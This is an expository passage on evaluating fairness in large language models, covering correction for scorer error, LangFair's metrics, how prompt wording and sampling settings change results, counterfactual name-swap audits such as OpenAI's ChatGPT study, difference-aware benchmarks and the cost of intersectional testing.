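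Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for LLM judges and add a confidence interval. The correction requires a calibration set, a sample of texts that both people and the scorer have labelled. The harmful texts in the sample provide an estimate of s and the harmless ones an estimate of f. Lee and colleagues treat the human labels as the truth and assume that raters agree or have a rule for settling disagreements, which is a big assumption for a subjective category such as stereotyping.

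A fairness comparison needs a separate calibration set for each group. If the evaluator pools the two groups and uses the average false positive rate of 3.5% for both, the "corrected" rates are 0.9% for group A and 7.1% for group B. Group B then appears to be treated eight times as badly as group A, compared with about twice as badly in the raw figures.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar failure when comparing two language models. Fiedler measures a judge's quality by s − f, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on answers from the model Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. In one comparison, using the same calibration for both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Fiedler compared models, but the same arithmetic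 applies to social groups. Because the correction divides by s − f, a calibration mismatch has a larger effect when the judge is weak.

Calibration can require a lot of labelling. In one example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 calibration cases give a confidence interval less than ten percentage points wide. That may be acceptable for a model's accuracy, but it is too wide to be useful for a harm rate of 4%. In the invented example, 200 harmless texts about group B would leave an uncertainty of more than four points either way from the false positive rate alone. Reducing this to one point would take roughly 3,600 such texts, all labelled by people.

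The formula can also give impossible results. If the evaluator measured a rate of 5% for group B with a scorer whose false positive rate was 6%, the corrected rate would be negative. Error rates from a convenient validation set may not apply to the texts under test, for instance if the set consists of short comments and the model writes long letters. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when the proportion of harmful texts changes, but only if s and f stay the same.

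### Equal rates and fair treatment

Even with a perfect scorer, equal rates would not always mean fair treatment. Selection rates measure allocative harm fairly directly, since rates of 50% and 30% are the shares of each group that got a job. Representational harm lies in what the text says about a group, and equal rates don't remove it. A model that demeans both groups in 4% of its texts satisfies independence exactly, and its developer could close a gap between groups by making the model demean the better-treated group more often.

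A single score also leaves out much of the content, as the letters for Kelly and Joseph show. Those letters could contribute to allocative harm too, if an employer looking for a leader chose Joseph. But the employer would make that decision outside the system the evaluator is testing. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that they can't determine the real-world effects of the differences they measure.

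In other cases, fairness requires different output. Bouchard contrasts a careers adviser, which should make the same suggestions to male and female students, with a clinical system that may need to recommend different screening tests for men and women. A metric that penalises every difference would count the clinical system's correct advice as unfair.

Anthis and colleagues object more generally to fairness metrics for LLMs, most of which they describe as measuring the association between a protected attribute and some feature of the output, such as its sentiment. They point out that people rarely consider even an ordinary classifier fair just because its selection rates are equal across groups. They see little reason to think that measures of association can stand in for the formal criteria, even when a system has a single narrow purpose. With a general-purpose LLM, it is also unclear which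 population the criteria should apply to.

This argument is conceptual, and Anthis and colleagues do not present it as a mathematical proof. It limits what an evaluator can conclude from a small gap between groups, but a large gap may still indicate a real problem if the scorer didn't create it. Anthis and colleagues call for more evaluations tied to particular contexts of use.

### LangFair

Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) say in *LangFair* that AIF360, Fairlearn and Aequitas laid crucial groundwork but do not suit the generative, context-dependent nature of LLMs. Their open-source Python library, also called LangFair, comes from the American health company CVS Health. Users supply prompts from their own application, and the library generates the responses and computes the metrics. Many other LLM evaluations use a fixed set of test prompts. For example, Bi, Xie and colleagues (2025),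 in *A Group Fairness Lens for Large Language Models*, built a dataset of social groups and attributes for an open-ended writing task.

For closed tasks, LangFair keeps the older metrics almost unchanged. It can compare selection rates, false positive rates, false negative rates, false discovery rates and false omission rates (the share of rejected people who were qualified) between groups. It reports differences, as in AIF360, or ratios, as in Aequitas. It also follows the advice in Aequitas on when to look at false negatives and when to look at false positives. The user still has to know which group each input belongs to and, for the error rates, the correct answer.

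LangFair's metrics for generated text include counterfactual ones, which compare responses to pairs of prompts that differ only in a cue to a protected attribute.

| Metric | What it computes | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic fraction | Share of responses with a toxicity score of at least 0.5 | Toxicity classifier |
| Stereotype fraction | Share of responses with a stereotype score of at least 0.5 | Stereotype classifier |
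| Co-occurrence bias score | Whether stereotyped words appear more often near words for one group than near words for another | Word lists |
| Stereotypical associations | How far each stereotyped word's association with the groups departs from an even split | Word lists |
| Counterfactual sentiment parity | Difference between the sentiment scores of the two sets of responses, averaged over all thresholds | Sentiment classifier |
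| Counterfactual similarity | How alike the two responses are in wording or meaning | Word overlap or sentence embeddings |

The toxic and stereotype fractions do not compare groups. To compare groups, a user has to compute the fractions separately for the texts about each group, and then the scorer problem in the invented example fully applies.

The co-occurrence score does compare groups. For each stereotyped word, it divides the word's likelihood near terms for one group by its likelihood near terms for the other, takes the logarithm, and averages the results over the list. A word three times as likely near female terms contributes log 3, or about 1.1. In the formula as Bouchard prints it, a word three times as likely near male terms contributes −1.1, so the two stereotypes cancel out. The stereotypical associations metric avoids this by measuring how far each word is from an even split,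 regardless of direction. If "nurse" goes with female terms 75% of the time and male terms 25%, its distance is 0.25, and it would be the same if the percentages were reversed.

Measuring wording similarity also takes some preparation. Bouchard gives the example of two responses, "then he drove his car to work" and "then she drove her car to work". They share five of their seven words in order, so ROUGE-L, a standard measure, gives a similarity of 0.71. Masking the pronouns first raises it to 1. Even with masking, a low value is hard to interpret, because the same prompt can produce different texts on different runs.

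Bouchard tried the text metrics on five LLMs with five sets of prompts, collecting about 25,000 responses for each combination. Different metrics sometimes gave contradictory rankings for the same responses. On prompts about gender stereotypes, Gemini 2.5 Flash was the worst of the five models according to the stereotype classifier, which flagged 28% of its responses, but second best on the co-occurrence score. The two metrics measure different things, so both can be right. But two companies that each computed a different one could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

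LangFair comes with several toxicity classifiers, including Detoxify, and users can substitute their own or combine several. Whichever they use, the standard metrics are calculated as if its classifications were correct. Bouchard acknowledges that toxicity classifiers produce more false positives on text that mentions minority groups, which is the kind of text these evaluations contain. He read the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, along with borderline cases, and saw no systematic failures. This check could reveal a classifier that flags nearly everything about one group, but it could easily miss a false positive rate of 1% for one group and 6% for another. Bouchard did not measure how classifier errors affect the metrics, and he advises users to validate the classifiers on their own texts. To compare groups, this requires labelling a sample for each group by hand.

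## How prompts and sampling settings change a fairness result

The hiring table has one row for each of the 200 people who applied for the job. Its selection rates describe those applicants and are a reasonable guide to the next round if similar people apply. A test of the cover-letter chatbot has no ready-made set of cases, so someone at the firm has to write the prompts, decide how many concern nursing jobs and how many banking, and choose the decoding settings. Another evaluator would write different prompts and might get a different result.

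### The missing population

Anthis and colleagues argue that a general-purpose LLM has no identifiable target population, meaning no definite set of people across whom group fairness should hold. Developers of a system that predicts reoffending usually aim for fairness in one jurisdiction, with its particular mix of ages and races. An LLM's training data does not define such a population, because a corpus of text is not a database of people and their characteristics. People also use the model for many different purposes within every population.

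The argument relies on a theorem in *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021). The paper proves that a regulator cannot clean a dataset once and guarantee that every classifier using it will be fair, even when fairness means demographic parity. For any classifier that accepts some people and rejects others, and any division of people into two groups, there is some population in which the groups' acceptance rates differ by more than 0.9.

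The proof relies on the fact that the classifier does not treat everyone alike, so it must accept somebody in one group and reject somebody in the other. In a population made up of only those two kinds of people, one group has an acceptance rate of 1 and the other a rate of 0. In the hiring example, this population could be the 50 applicants from group A whom the model selected and the 70 from group B whom it rejected. The gap grows from 20 percentage points to 100 even though the model has not changed.

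That population is contrived, and the theorem does not show that any real group of users is treated unfairly. It also applies to loan classifiers as much as to LLMs. Lechner and colleagues give a more ordinary example, in which a training set has 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, while a bank branch receives 80 applications from the first group and 37 from the second. The bank can address this mismatch by auditing the branch's own applicants. The developer of a general assistant has no list of applicants, so evaluators use a set of prompts instead.

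### One model, opposite verdicts

Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, tested how much the choice of prompts matters. They varied the evaluation but always used the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open LLM. Every prompt described a Christian or Muslim man or woman who worked as a CEO, nurse, engineer or teacher.

The prompts came in four families, which asked for a profile of a job applicant, a short story, a bullet-point account of a workplace incident, or an HR memo assessing a candidate. Each family had five paraphrases, and there were 320 different prompts in total. The researchers ran each prompt ten times, using five random seeds (numbers that fix the sequence of random draws) at each of two decoding settings, a stricter one with a temperature of 0.2 and a looser one with a temperature of 0.7. This produced 3,200 texts.

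The scorer counted a text as stereotyped if it contained any of twelve words, including "submissive", "fanatical", "traditional" and "quiet". An illustrative alarm rule flagged the model if more than 5% of the texts in any slice were counted as stereotyped.

| Prompt family | Christian men | Muslim men | Christian women | Muslim women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant profile | 6.5% | 1.5% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
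| Short story | 21.0% | 23.0% | 18.5% | 13.5% |
| Workplace incident | 4.0% | 13.0% | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| HR memo | 0.5% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 1.0% |

The worst-slice rates were therefore 6.5%, 23%, 13% and 4%. An evaluator who used only stories would flag every slice, and one who used only memos would flag none. (The paper's appendix mentions two other figures for the memos in passing, but 4% is the one that matches its full results.)

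Averaged over the four families, the slices looked much more alike, with rates from 5.3% for Muslim women to 10.4% for Muslim men. Across all the audit's measures, the largest gap between slices was six points, for the use of titles such as "Mr". But these averages hid differences that ran in opposite directions. Muslim men had a higher stereotype rate than Christian men in the incident reports and a lower one in the applicant profiles. The gap also reversed between occupations. Among CEOs the rate was 12% for Muslim men and 3% for Christian men, while among nurses it was 5.5% and 15%.

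### A statistical check of the audit

Each figure in the table comes from 200 texts. If those texts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the worst slice would be 3.8% to 10.8% for the applicant profiles and 2.0% to 7.7% for the memos. Both intervals contain the 5% alarm line, so the profiles' failure and the memos' pass could both be due to chance. The interval for the stories is 17.7% to 29.3%, well above both the alarm line and the memos' interval.

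The real uncertainty is larger, because the 200 texts came from only 20 prompts and answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. A standard correction divides the sample size by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of runs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. With ten runs and an assumed correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 2.8, and 200 texts are worth about 71 independent ones. The interval for the memos widens to 1.3% to 11.4% and the one for the stories to about 15% to 34%. They still don't overlap.

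The alarm rule also triggers too easily because it depends on the highest of four noisy rates. If the true rate were 4% in every slice, then with 200 independent texts per slice, a given slice would exceed 5% by chance about 18% of the time, and at least one of the four would do so about 55% of the time.

In a separate run, Vladimirova and colleagues kept the prompts fixed and changed only the seed. The worst-slice rate ranged from 9.4% to 12.5% across five seeds, which they consider enough to change a verdict near the threshold. However, each seed had only 32 texts per slice, so the lowest and highest rates probably differ by one flagged text (three versus four). All five seeds gave the same verdict because every rate was above the 5% threshold.

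The keyword list is a bigger weakness because it would count any mention of a quiet office as a stereotype. The stories were also longer than the other texts. Much of the gap between 23% and 4% may come from comparing fiction with memos. Vladimirova and colleagues accept that these patterns reflect the task in each prompt family, not the model's fairness. A 5% limit therefore means little unless the evaluator also specifies the kind of text.

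### Wording and randomness in newer models

One small model and a word list are weak evidence, but larger studies have also found unstable results. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (Tang, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on two sets of multiple-choice questions, one of which was BBQ, a widely used test of social stereotypes. The researchers changed only the format of the answer options and whether the model answered before or after giving its reasons. This produced 22 versions of each test, and they ran every version five times.

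On BBQ, the choice of version explained a median of 55% of the variation in a model's bias score for questions with enough context to answer, and 61% for ambiguous questions. On the other test, the medians were 85% and 90%. With 22 versions and five runs, chance alone would produce about 19%, so these percentages somewhat overstate the effect, though it is still large. Some scores also changed sign. On a scale where 0 is unbiased, GLM 4.7 Flash scored −0.145 on sexual orientation in one version and +0.005 in another, a change from a modest bias to almost none.

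An LLM's answers to multiple-choice questions can change with the question format because the model processes the format along with the content. This instability can't come from open-ended output, since the model only has to choose between three answers. A conventional classifier takes named columns as input and has no question format to vary.

*BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) separated the effect of wording from randomness. The researchers asked eight models whether they agreed with 200 stereotypical statements. The answer changed in 10.5% of cases across three equivalent wordings of the question and, even at temperature zero, in 6.3% of cases across three identical calls. An evaluator who tested only the rewordings would wrongly attribute much of this random variation to wording. Rewording mostly preserved the ranking of the models, but putting the same statements into four different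 test formats changed the order of 9 of the 28 pairs of models.

The evidence on temperature is mixed. In the Qwen audit, the looser setting changed the slices' overall stereotype rates by between −0.2 and +2.3 points. *FAIRGAMER* (2025), a study of LLM-controlled video-game characters, found that raising DeepSeek-V3.2's temperature from 0 to 1 changed its bias score by at most about 5%. In *LLMs on Trial* (2025), a test of judicial fairness, higher temperatures made models less consistent but produced fewer statistically significant biases. Random variation makes a bias of the same size harder to detect, so this doesn't necessarily mean the models became fairer.

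Vladimirova and colleagues told a Mistral model that one of two people, Philippe and Elena, was a top manager and the other an assistant, gave it an irrelevant fact about each, and asked it to guess who was who. With one pair of facts, the model chose Elena as manager in 50% of answers and Philippe in 26% at the stricter sampling setting. At the looser setting, it chose Elena in 26% and Philippe in 28%. They describe this as a flipped verdict, but there were only 50 answers at each setting. Philippe led by 14 answers to 13, so Elena's lead disappeared but did not clearly reverse.

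*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports that OpenAI's reasoning models accept only a temperature of 1, so evaluators can't test whether a fairness result for those models changes at other temperatures.

### Short tests and realistic tasks

Even a perfectly stable test is of little use if it does not predict how a model behaves in practice. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) compared a short test of gender bias with three longer writing tasks, using the same 40 occupations in all four. The short test gives the model a fragment such as "accountant is" and measures the probability that the next word is male or female. The longer tasks ask it to write a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have a certain job, a description of an imaginary user of a product, and a paragraph for people learning English.

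The researchers computed three scores for each task. Suppose a model writes 80% of its accountants and 20% of its nurses as men. Its neutrality score, the average distance from an even split, is 0.6. Its skew, the overall tilt towards men, is 0 because the two occupations cancel out. Its stereotype score, which measures how far the texts follow the existing gender majority in each job, is 0.6.

The short test is a poor substitute for the longer tasks because its ranking of the models hardly predicted theirs. The nine rank correlations between the short test and the longer tasks averaged 0.12 and ranged from −0.39 to 0.57, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. For every score, the model that was least biased on the short test was not the least biased on any of the longer tasks. The longer tasks hardly predicted each other either, with average correlations of 0.04, 0.06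 and 0.18.

These correlations are imprecise because they rest on only seven models. Lum and colleagues tested nine, but they couldn't run the short test on GPT-4 and Mixtral because they lacked next-word probabilities for them. With seven models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily miss a moderate relationship. The seven were also all older models from two families, three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Flan-PaLM. The results don't support using the short test as a substitute, but they don't prove that it is useless. The researchers also devised the longer tasks themselves, though scores varied less when these tasks were reworded than when the short test was.

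Later work is consistent with this but does not repeat the comparison on current text models. In *Do Bias Benchmarks Generalise?*, Bokkahalli Satish, Henter and Székely (2025) found that, for models that take speech as input, results on one multiple-choice test of gender bias did not reliably predict results on another, or on long-form tasks. The nine reversals that Gan and colleagues found involved newer models, including GPT-5.4, but all the formats they tested had fixed answers.

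Tang and colleagues are more optimistic about finding something stable. They put two copies of a model into conversation, gave one a social identity, and measured how often each copy gave up its own answer for the other's. Over 8 million conversations, they found patterns of unequal treatment that were specific to each model and recurred across different sets of questions. These patterns may be a real property of a model, but how readily a chatbot gives way in an argument is weak evidence of how fairly it writes cover letters for Kelly and Joseph.

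### What better sampling can fix

Reporting uncertainty is the easiest improvement, but small error margins require many texts. To estimate a rate of 5% to within one percentage point, an evaluator needs about 1,800 independent texts. Doing this for every combination of four slices and four prompt families takes roughly 29,000 texts, ideally each from its own prompt. Vladimirova and colleagues also want evaluators to disclose their prompts, settings and scorers on a standard form called a Fairness Card.

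An audit can gain more from adding new prompts than from repeating the same ones. Gan and colleagues simulated audits with a budget of 200 answers per model. When all 200 came from a single prompt template, the bias score differed from the full benchmark's result by an average of 10.6 points. When the answers were drawn at random from 360 templates, the average error was 1.9 points. Both approaches used the same number of model calls, but the second required someone to write more templates. The full benchmark's result was an average that gave 18 conditions equal weight, and the researchers treat weighting by real use as a separate problem.

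Rerunning unchanged prompts shows how often a model's answers change by chance. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) does this for LLMs that rate call-centre workers. Changing an identity cue altered 5.41% of Claude 4 Sonnet's assessments, while rerunning the same prompts altered 1.33%. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 10.88% and 9.00%. Without the reruns, DeepSeek-R1 would look about twice as biased as Claude, although most of its changes could be ordinary inconsistency.

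The evaluator still needs prompts from real use to make the set representative. Lum and colleagues suggest WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots, and Anthis and colleagues call on companies to share information about how people use their models. OpenAI could study the effect of names over millions of ChatGPT conversations because it had the logs. Outsiders usually don't have such logs, and sharing them puts users' privacy at risk. Logs also leave out people who gave up on a product because it served them badly.

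For a single application, real prompts largely restore the missing population. The firm with the cover-letter chatbot can sample its own applicants' requests, much as the bank can audit its own branch. But each new application needs its own evaluation. Anthis and colleagues point out that the work multiplies with every additional population, use and protected attribute, until there is too much to do by hand. They suggest using LLMs to generate and judge tests, though this could add those models' biases to the result. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) takes a step in this direction by generating realistic questions that people then verify. Searching for questions that provoke bias is a good way to find problems, but it can't show how often they occur in ordinary use.

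For a general assistant, the overall result also depends on how much each use counts. If people used the Qwen model only for applicant profiles and incident reports, and the measured rates were exact, Christian men would have the higher overall stereotype rate when profiles made up more than about 64% of requests, and Muslim men would when profiles made up less. The provider could look up the current share in its logs, but it might be different next month. Counting every request equally would also let a popular, trivial use outweigh a rare one that affects somebody's job. A larger sample can't settle how much each use should count, because that is a value judgement.

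## Protected attributes when there is no column for them

Even with a representative set of prompts, an evaluator has to decide which group each text belongs to. In the hiring table, column A holds one value for each applicant's group. A chatbot's output has no such column and often involves more than one person.

### Whose attribute is at stake

Eloundou and colleagues imagine a user called Lakisha who is writing a reference letter for Emily, a candidate for a job at Harvard. Lakisha may get a worse draft because of her own name, and Emily may get a weaker recommendation because of hers. If Lakisha then asks for a story about a professor, the fictional professor also has a sex and perhaps a race. The people who wrote the model's training texts had protected attributes too.

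| Person | Example | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| User | Lakisha | A less useful or more stereotyped answer |
| Real person written about | Emily | A weaker recommendation |
| Invented or depicted person | The professor in the story | A stereotype about a group, with no individual victim |
| Author of training text | A blogger whose posts the developer collected or left out | Loss of a community's voice, or use of its work without credit |

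A tabular toolkit groups results by the one person each row describes, normally the person whose loan or job depends on the prediction. When a user asks a chatbot about a job candidate, an evaluator could load either person's group into Fairlearn's array of protected attributes, and MetricFrame would report a gap in both cases. Grouping by user would show a gap in the service users get, while grouping by candidate would show a gap in how the chatbot describes candidates.

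Eloundou and colleagues call fairness to the user "first-person fairness". Most earlier research dealt with third-person fairness, which concerns people whom a system ranks or evaluates, such as loan applicants. Eloundou and colleagues argue that people probably use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's, and OpenAI's rules already prohibit some high-stakes automated decisions.

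Invented people have no recorded attributes, so a scorer has to guess them from pronouns or, in an image, from appearance. Anthis and colleagues note that some generated images don't clearly show any particular race. The right target is also uncertain. They describe it as an open question whether image searches for "CEO" should show men and women equally or in the proportions found among CEOs where the user lives.

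The people who wrote the training text are the hardest to study. Anthis and colleagues are concerned that developers' filters for "quality" text exclude some voices more than others. Outsiders can rarely check this, because developers publish little about their training data even when they release the model.

### Why text has no column to delete

The simplest way to stop a model from using a protected attribute in tabular data is to delete the column. This approach is called fairness through unawareness, and seven of the 11 practitioners in Deng's Fairlearn study tried it. Anthis and colleagues illustrate it with the Apple Card. Several married couples discovered that the wife had a much lower credit limit than her husband, and Goldman Sachs, which managed the card, replied that it did not base decisions on factors like gender. Both could be true, because other columns can act as proxies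 for gender. Still, a bank could at least delete the gender column and show that it had done so.

Anthis and colleagues use an invented sentence to show why the same operation fails on text. In it, Alice "grew up in Portugal" and therefore found a trip to South America easy. Suppose national origin is the protected attribute. Deleting "Portugal" breaks the grammar, and deleting "in Portugal" leaves growing up as the reason the trip was easy, which makes no sense. Replacing the phrase with "in a country" fixes the grammar but removes the hint that Alice went to Brazil, where people speak Portuguese. If the story goes on to describe her other travels, her origin may matter throughout.

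Other clues are less visible. Anthis and colleagues cite evidence that people in groups of lower social status use first-person pronouns more often, so even the word "I" carries a little information about the writer. In languages with gendered nouns, such as Spanish and German, removing gender might require new words. A developer would have to make such changes across an enormous body of text, often without the writers' consent.

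LLMs can pick up these clues. Anthis and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Staab and colleagues in which ChatGPT, Claude and other LLMs easily guessed personal characteristics from people's Reddit profiles. A company therefore can't ensure unawareness by hiding the account holder's name, although the study doesn't show that a chatbot makes such guesses while drafting a cover letter, or that they would change the draft.

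LangFair, a library from CVS Health, still includes an unawareness check. According to Bouchard and colleagues, it searches prompts for words that refer to protected groups, with built-in support for gender and for race or ethnicity. If it finds none, its automatic evaluation skips the counterfactual metrics. A request from Lakisha that contains no such words could pass the check, although her name and prose might both indicate her race or gender. Users can add their own word lists, but these can't capture writing style.

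### Counterfactual prompt pairs

Since a developer can't keep the model unaware, an evaluator can test whether a cue to the attribute changes the output. On a table, this can be as simple as flipping the value in one column and running the model again. For the cover-letter chatbot, it takes five steps:

1. Take a request from real use and decide whose attribute to vary. In "I'm Emily. Write me a cover letter for this engineering job", it is the user's.
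2. Write a second version that differs only in the cue, for instance with "Greg" in place of "Emily", or with the request rewritten in another dialect. Use several names for each group, so that one unusual name doesn't decide the result.
3. Keep the model version, the decoding settings and any hidden instructions the same.
4. Generate many responses to each version.
5. Score the responses and compare the two sets, counting refusals as results.

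Vladimirova and colleagues point out that many audits discard refusals. They cite evidence that safety filters refuse requests at different rates depending on gender, nationality, religion and sexual orientation. An audit that scored only finished letters could find no difference between the two groups even if the chatbot declined to write a tenth of one group's letters.

The method comes from social science. In a 2004 experiment that Eloundou and colleagues describe, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious job applications to employers. Applications with white-sounding names such as Emily or Greg got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctly black-sounding names such as Lakisha or Jamal. Researchers have since run similar audits on LLMs in hiring.

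Random variation can look like a group effect. One user in a public collection of chats asked for projects for "ECE", which ChatGPT sometimes took to mean education and sometimes engineering. Suppose it chooses each meaning half the time whatever the user's name. If an evaluator generates one response for a woman and one for a man, there is a 25% chance that she gets education and he gets engineering, which looks like a stereotype, and a 25% chance of the reverse. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives zero, which is correct because the name has no effect.

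More generally, let p be the chance that a woman gets the education answer and q the chance that a man does. The net rate is

p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = p − q.

If the chances are 60% and 40%, stereotyped pairs make up 36% and reversed pairs 16%, a difference of 20 points. So for a prompt with two possible answers, the net rate equals the gap in selection rates that AIF360 would report. The old metric works here only because somebody has reduced the responses to two categories.

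Names are imprecise cues to protected attributes. Eloundou and colleagues cite research showing that language models associate names with gender, race, religion and age, to varying degrees. Replacing "Dorothy" with "Jayden" therefore changes the user's likely age as well as sex, and a name may also suggest social class. Using many names averages out the peculiarities of individual names, but it doesn't help if the names for one group tend to sound older or richer than those for the other. An evaluator can match the lists of names on age and class, or state the attribute in the prompt, though few users state their race when making a request.

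Dialect swaps test something narrower than counterfactual fairness, which formally requires that the model would have given the same person the same output if that person had belonged to another group. Anthis and colleagues argue that a realistic counterfactual would change more than the writing style, since someone who had grown up in another group might have had a different career and might have asked the chatbot for something else. Converting a request from standard American English to African American English is still useful for testing whether the model responds to dialect.

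For the comparison in the last step, LangFair can measure how similar two responses are, but similarity doesn't show whether one is better. Two excellent letters may share few phrases because they emphasise different jobs on a long résumé, and letters that match almost word for word may still differ in whether they call the applicant "a leader" or "a helper". An evaluator who wants to know whether one group gets worse letters also has to score each letter's quality.

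### OpenAI's study of user names

The largest application of this method is the ChatGPT study by Eloundou and colleagues. The study began with about 11.4 million real prompts, and an LLM matched about 30% of them to one of 66 common tasks in nine domains, such as employment and travel. The researchers limited the number of prompts for each task and removed duplicates, then tested models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview on the remaining 1.1 million.

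They used 350 first names to represent men and women and four racial or ethnic groups. For each prompt, they drew two names at random from each group, which produced four pairs to compare. They supplied the name through either ChatGPT's Memory, which stores facts from earlier chats, or its Custom Instructions, where users can describe themselves. ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats at the time.

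When the LLM judge was told which response went to which group, it labelled nearly any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after the groups were swapped. The groups were therefore hidden, and the judge was asked to infer which response would stereotypically go to which group.

The study found no statistically significant differences in response quality, such as accuracy or clarity, by gender or race. Harmful gender stereotypes were rare overall. Reversed stereotypes occurred only about a tenth as often as the expected kind, so chance doesn't explain most of the stereotyped pairs. Stereotype rates were roughly twice as high when the model received the name through Memory as when it received it through Custom Instructions. On 19 tasks chosen partly because they showed bias, the finished models had rates about 3 to 12 times lower than the same models before reinforcement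 learning, a late stage of training that rewards preferred responses.

The researchers also searched for differences too small to see in any one pair. In 52.1% of comparisons, the judge selected the response to the female name as using simpler language, where 50% would mean no difference. This result is less reliable because the correlation between the judge's ratings and people's was only 0.48 for simple language, compared with 0.86 for gender stereotypes. For stereotypes about race, it ranged from 0.75 for Asian names to 0.34 for Hispanic ones.

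The study covers only the first message of each chat, because changing the first response could change what the user writes next. All the prompts were in English. More importantly, swapping the name while keeping the prompt can't detect unequal treatment caused by how people write or what they ask about. Eloundou and colleagues cite other research in which GPT-4 gave less accurate answers to users with weaker English.

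OpenAI still includes a first-person fairness evaluation in its system cards, the documents that report a model's safety tests. There is one in the card for GPT-5.5, and the card for GPT-5.6 describes the current version. The user gives a typical male or female name and makes a request, such as "Write a fairytale", and GPT-4o rates the differences between the responses. The evaluation uses just over 600 prompts, chosen because an older model, GPT-4o mini, showed high rates of bias on them. OpenAI considers these prompts about ten times harder than normal traffic, so it divides the result by ten to estimate the rate in ordinary use. That factor may not hold for a newer model, which could have improved on these prompts and developed problems on others. This version compares only male and female names, so it does not measure racial bias.

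### When equal treatment is the wrong target

A counterfactual pair can show that two responses differ, but not whether they should. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue that fairness research has too often treated every difference between groups as a fault. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and judged that 32 rewarded treating all groups alike. Only three both required the model to distinguish between groups and made clear whether the question was about facts or values.

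Their examples come from history, law and medicine. In history, equal treatment can produce absurd results, as when Gemini generated racially diverse images of Nazis or suggested that Benedict Cumberbatch play the last emperor of China. In law, compulsory military service in the United States applies only to men. An American shop that bans headwear may refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap, but it has to make reasonable allowance for a hijab. In medicine, they cite a study in which models that ignored race could be worse at correcting racial disparities. Anthis and colleagues add that sex and pregnancy may be essential to a medical decision.

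Wang and colleagues built eight multiple-choice tests of 2,000 questions each. Four test facts, covering religion, employment, law and asylum, and four test value judgements, such as which of two insults does more harm. In each test, half the questions call for distinguishing between two groups and half call for treating them the same. The first score, DiffAware, is the share of the "different" questions that a model answers correctly. The second, CtxtAware, drops when the model makes distinctions where it shouldn't:

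CtxtAware = c / (c + w),

where c is the number of "different" questions answered correctly and w is the number of "same" questions on which the model wrongly picks a group. Suppose a model answers 600 of the 1,000 "different" questions correctly and wrongly picks a group on 200 of the "same" questions. It scores 0.60 on DiffAware and 600/800, or 0.75, on CtxtAware. Random guessing scores a third on both, and a model that never distinguishes between groups scores zero on DiffAware.

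The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o looked fairest on older benchmarks, scoring at least 0.95, but they rarely scored above 0.75 on the new tests. More capable models had higher CtxtAware scores but not higher DiffAware scores, although ten models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship between capability and DiffAware.

Telling three larger models to be unbiased, using four instructions from earlier papers, lowered their DiffAware scores in nearly every case, most of all on questions about values. It also changed some factual answers, so that a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was. Asylum was the exception, perhaps because the instructions made models more willing to accept one group's claim than to reject both. Prompts that encouraged distinctions had the opposite effect,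 raising DiffAware and lowering CtxtAware. A single instruction can therefore make a model draw more or fewer distinctions, but is unlikely to make it draw them in the right cases.

The factual questions are the strongest part of this evidence because anyone can check the answers. The value questions depend on contested views. One is whether there should be more effort to increase the number of Black management analysts, and an opponent of affirmative action would reject the official answer. Wang and colleagues accept this and let users choose which tests to apply. Four of the eight tests are specific to the United States, and none covers medicine. All eight have correct answers because they are closed tasks. For a cover letter or a story, an evaluator still has to decide, prompt by prompt, which differences are acceptable before judging the results of a swap test.

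### Counting the intersections

The comparisons so far have involved one or two attributes, but people belong to several groups at once, and unfairness may affect only a particular combination. In OpenAI's study, for example, gender stereotyping was highest for white-sounding names and lowest for Asian-sounding ones. Vladimirova and colleagues want evaluators to declare in advance which combinations they will test and how many texts they will use for each.

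The number of combinations grows quickly. Take six attributes: two sexes, five racial groups, six religious categories, four age bands, three sexual orientations, and disabled or not. They give

2 × 5 × 6 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 1,440 slices.

With 200 texts for each slice, as in the Qwen audit, one prompt family takes 288,000 generations, and four families take over 1.1 million. The 1,440 slices are also too many for the hiring table, whose 200 applicants can fill at most 200 of them. A tabular auditor is limited by the number of people in the data, while an evaluator of a generative model can keep producing text until money or time runs out.

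Checking the scorer would take even more work. If its error rates differ between slices and people label 200 texts per slice to calibrate it, they have to label 288,000 texts, so many that they might as well score every text themselves.

Comparing each slice with one reference slice, as Aequitas does, takes 1,439 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about 72 of them would raise a false alarm even if the model treated everyone identically. A strict correction for the number of tests avoids this but makes real gaps hard to detect. With 200 texts per slice and a stereotype rate of 5% in the reference slice, the difference would count as significant only if another slice's rate reached about 18%.

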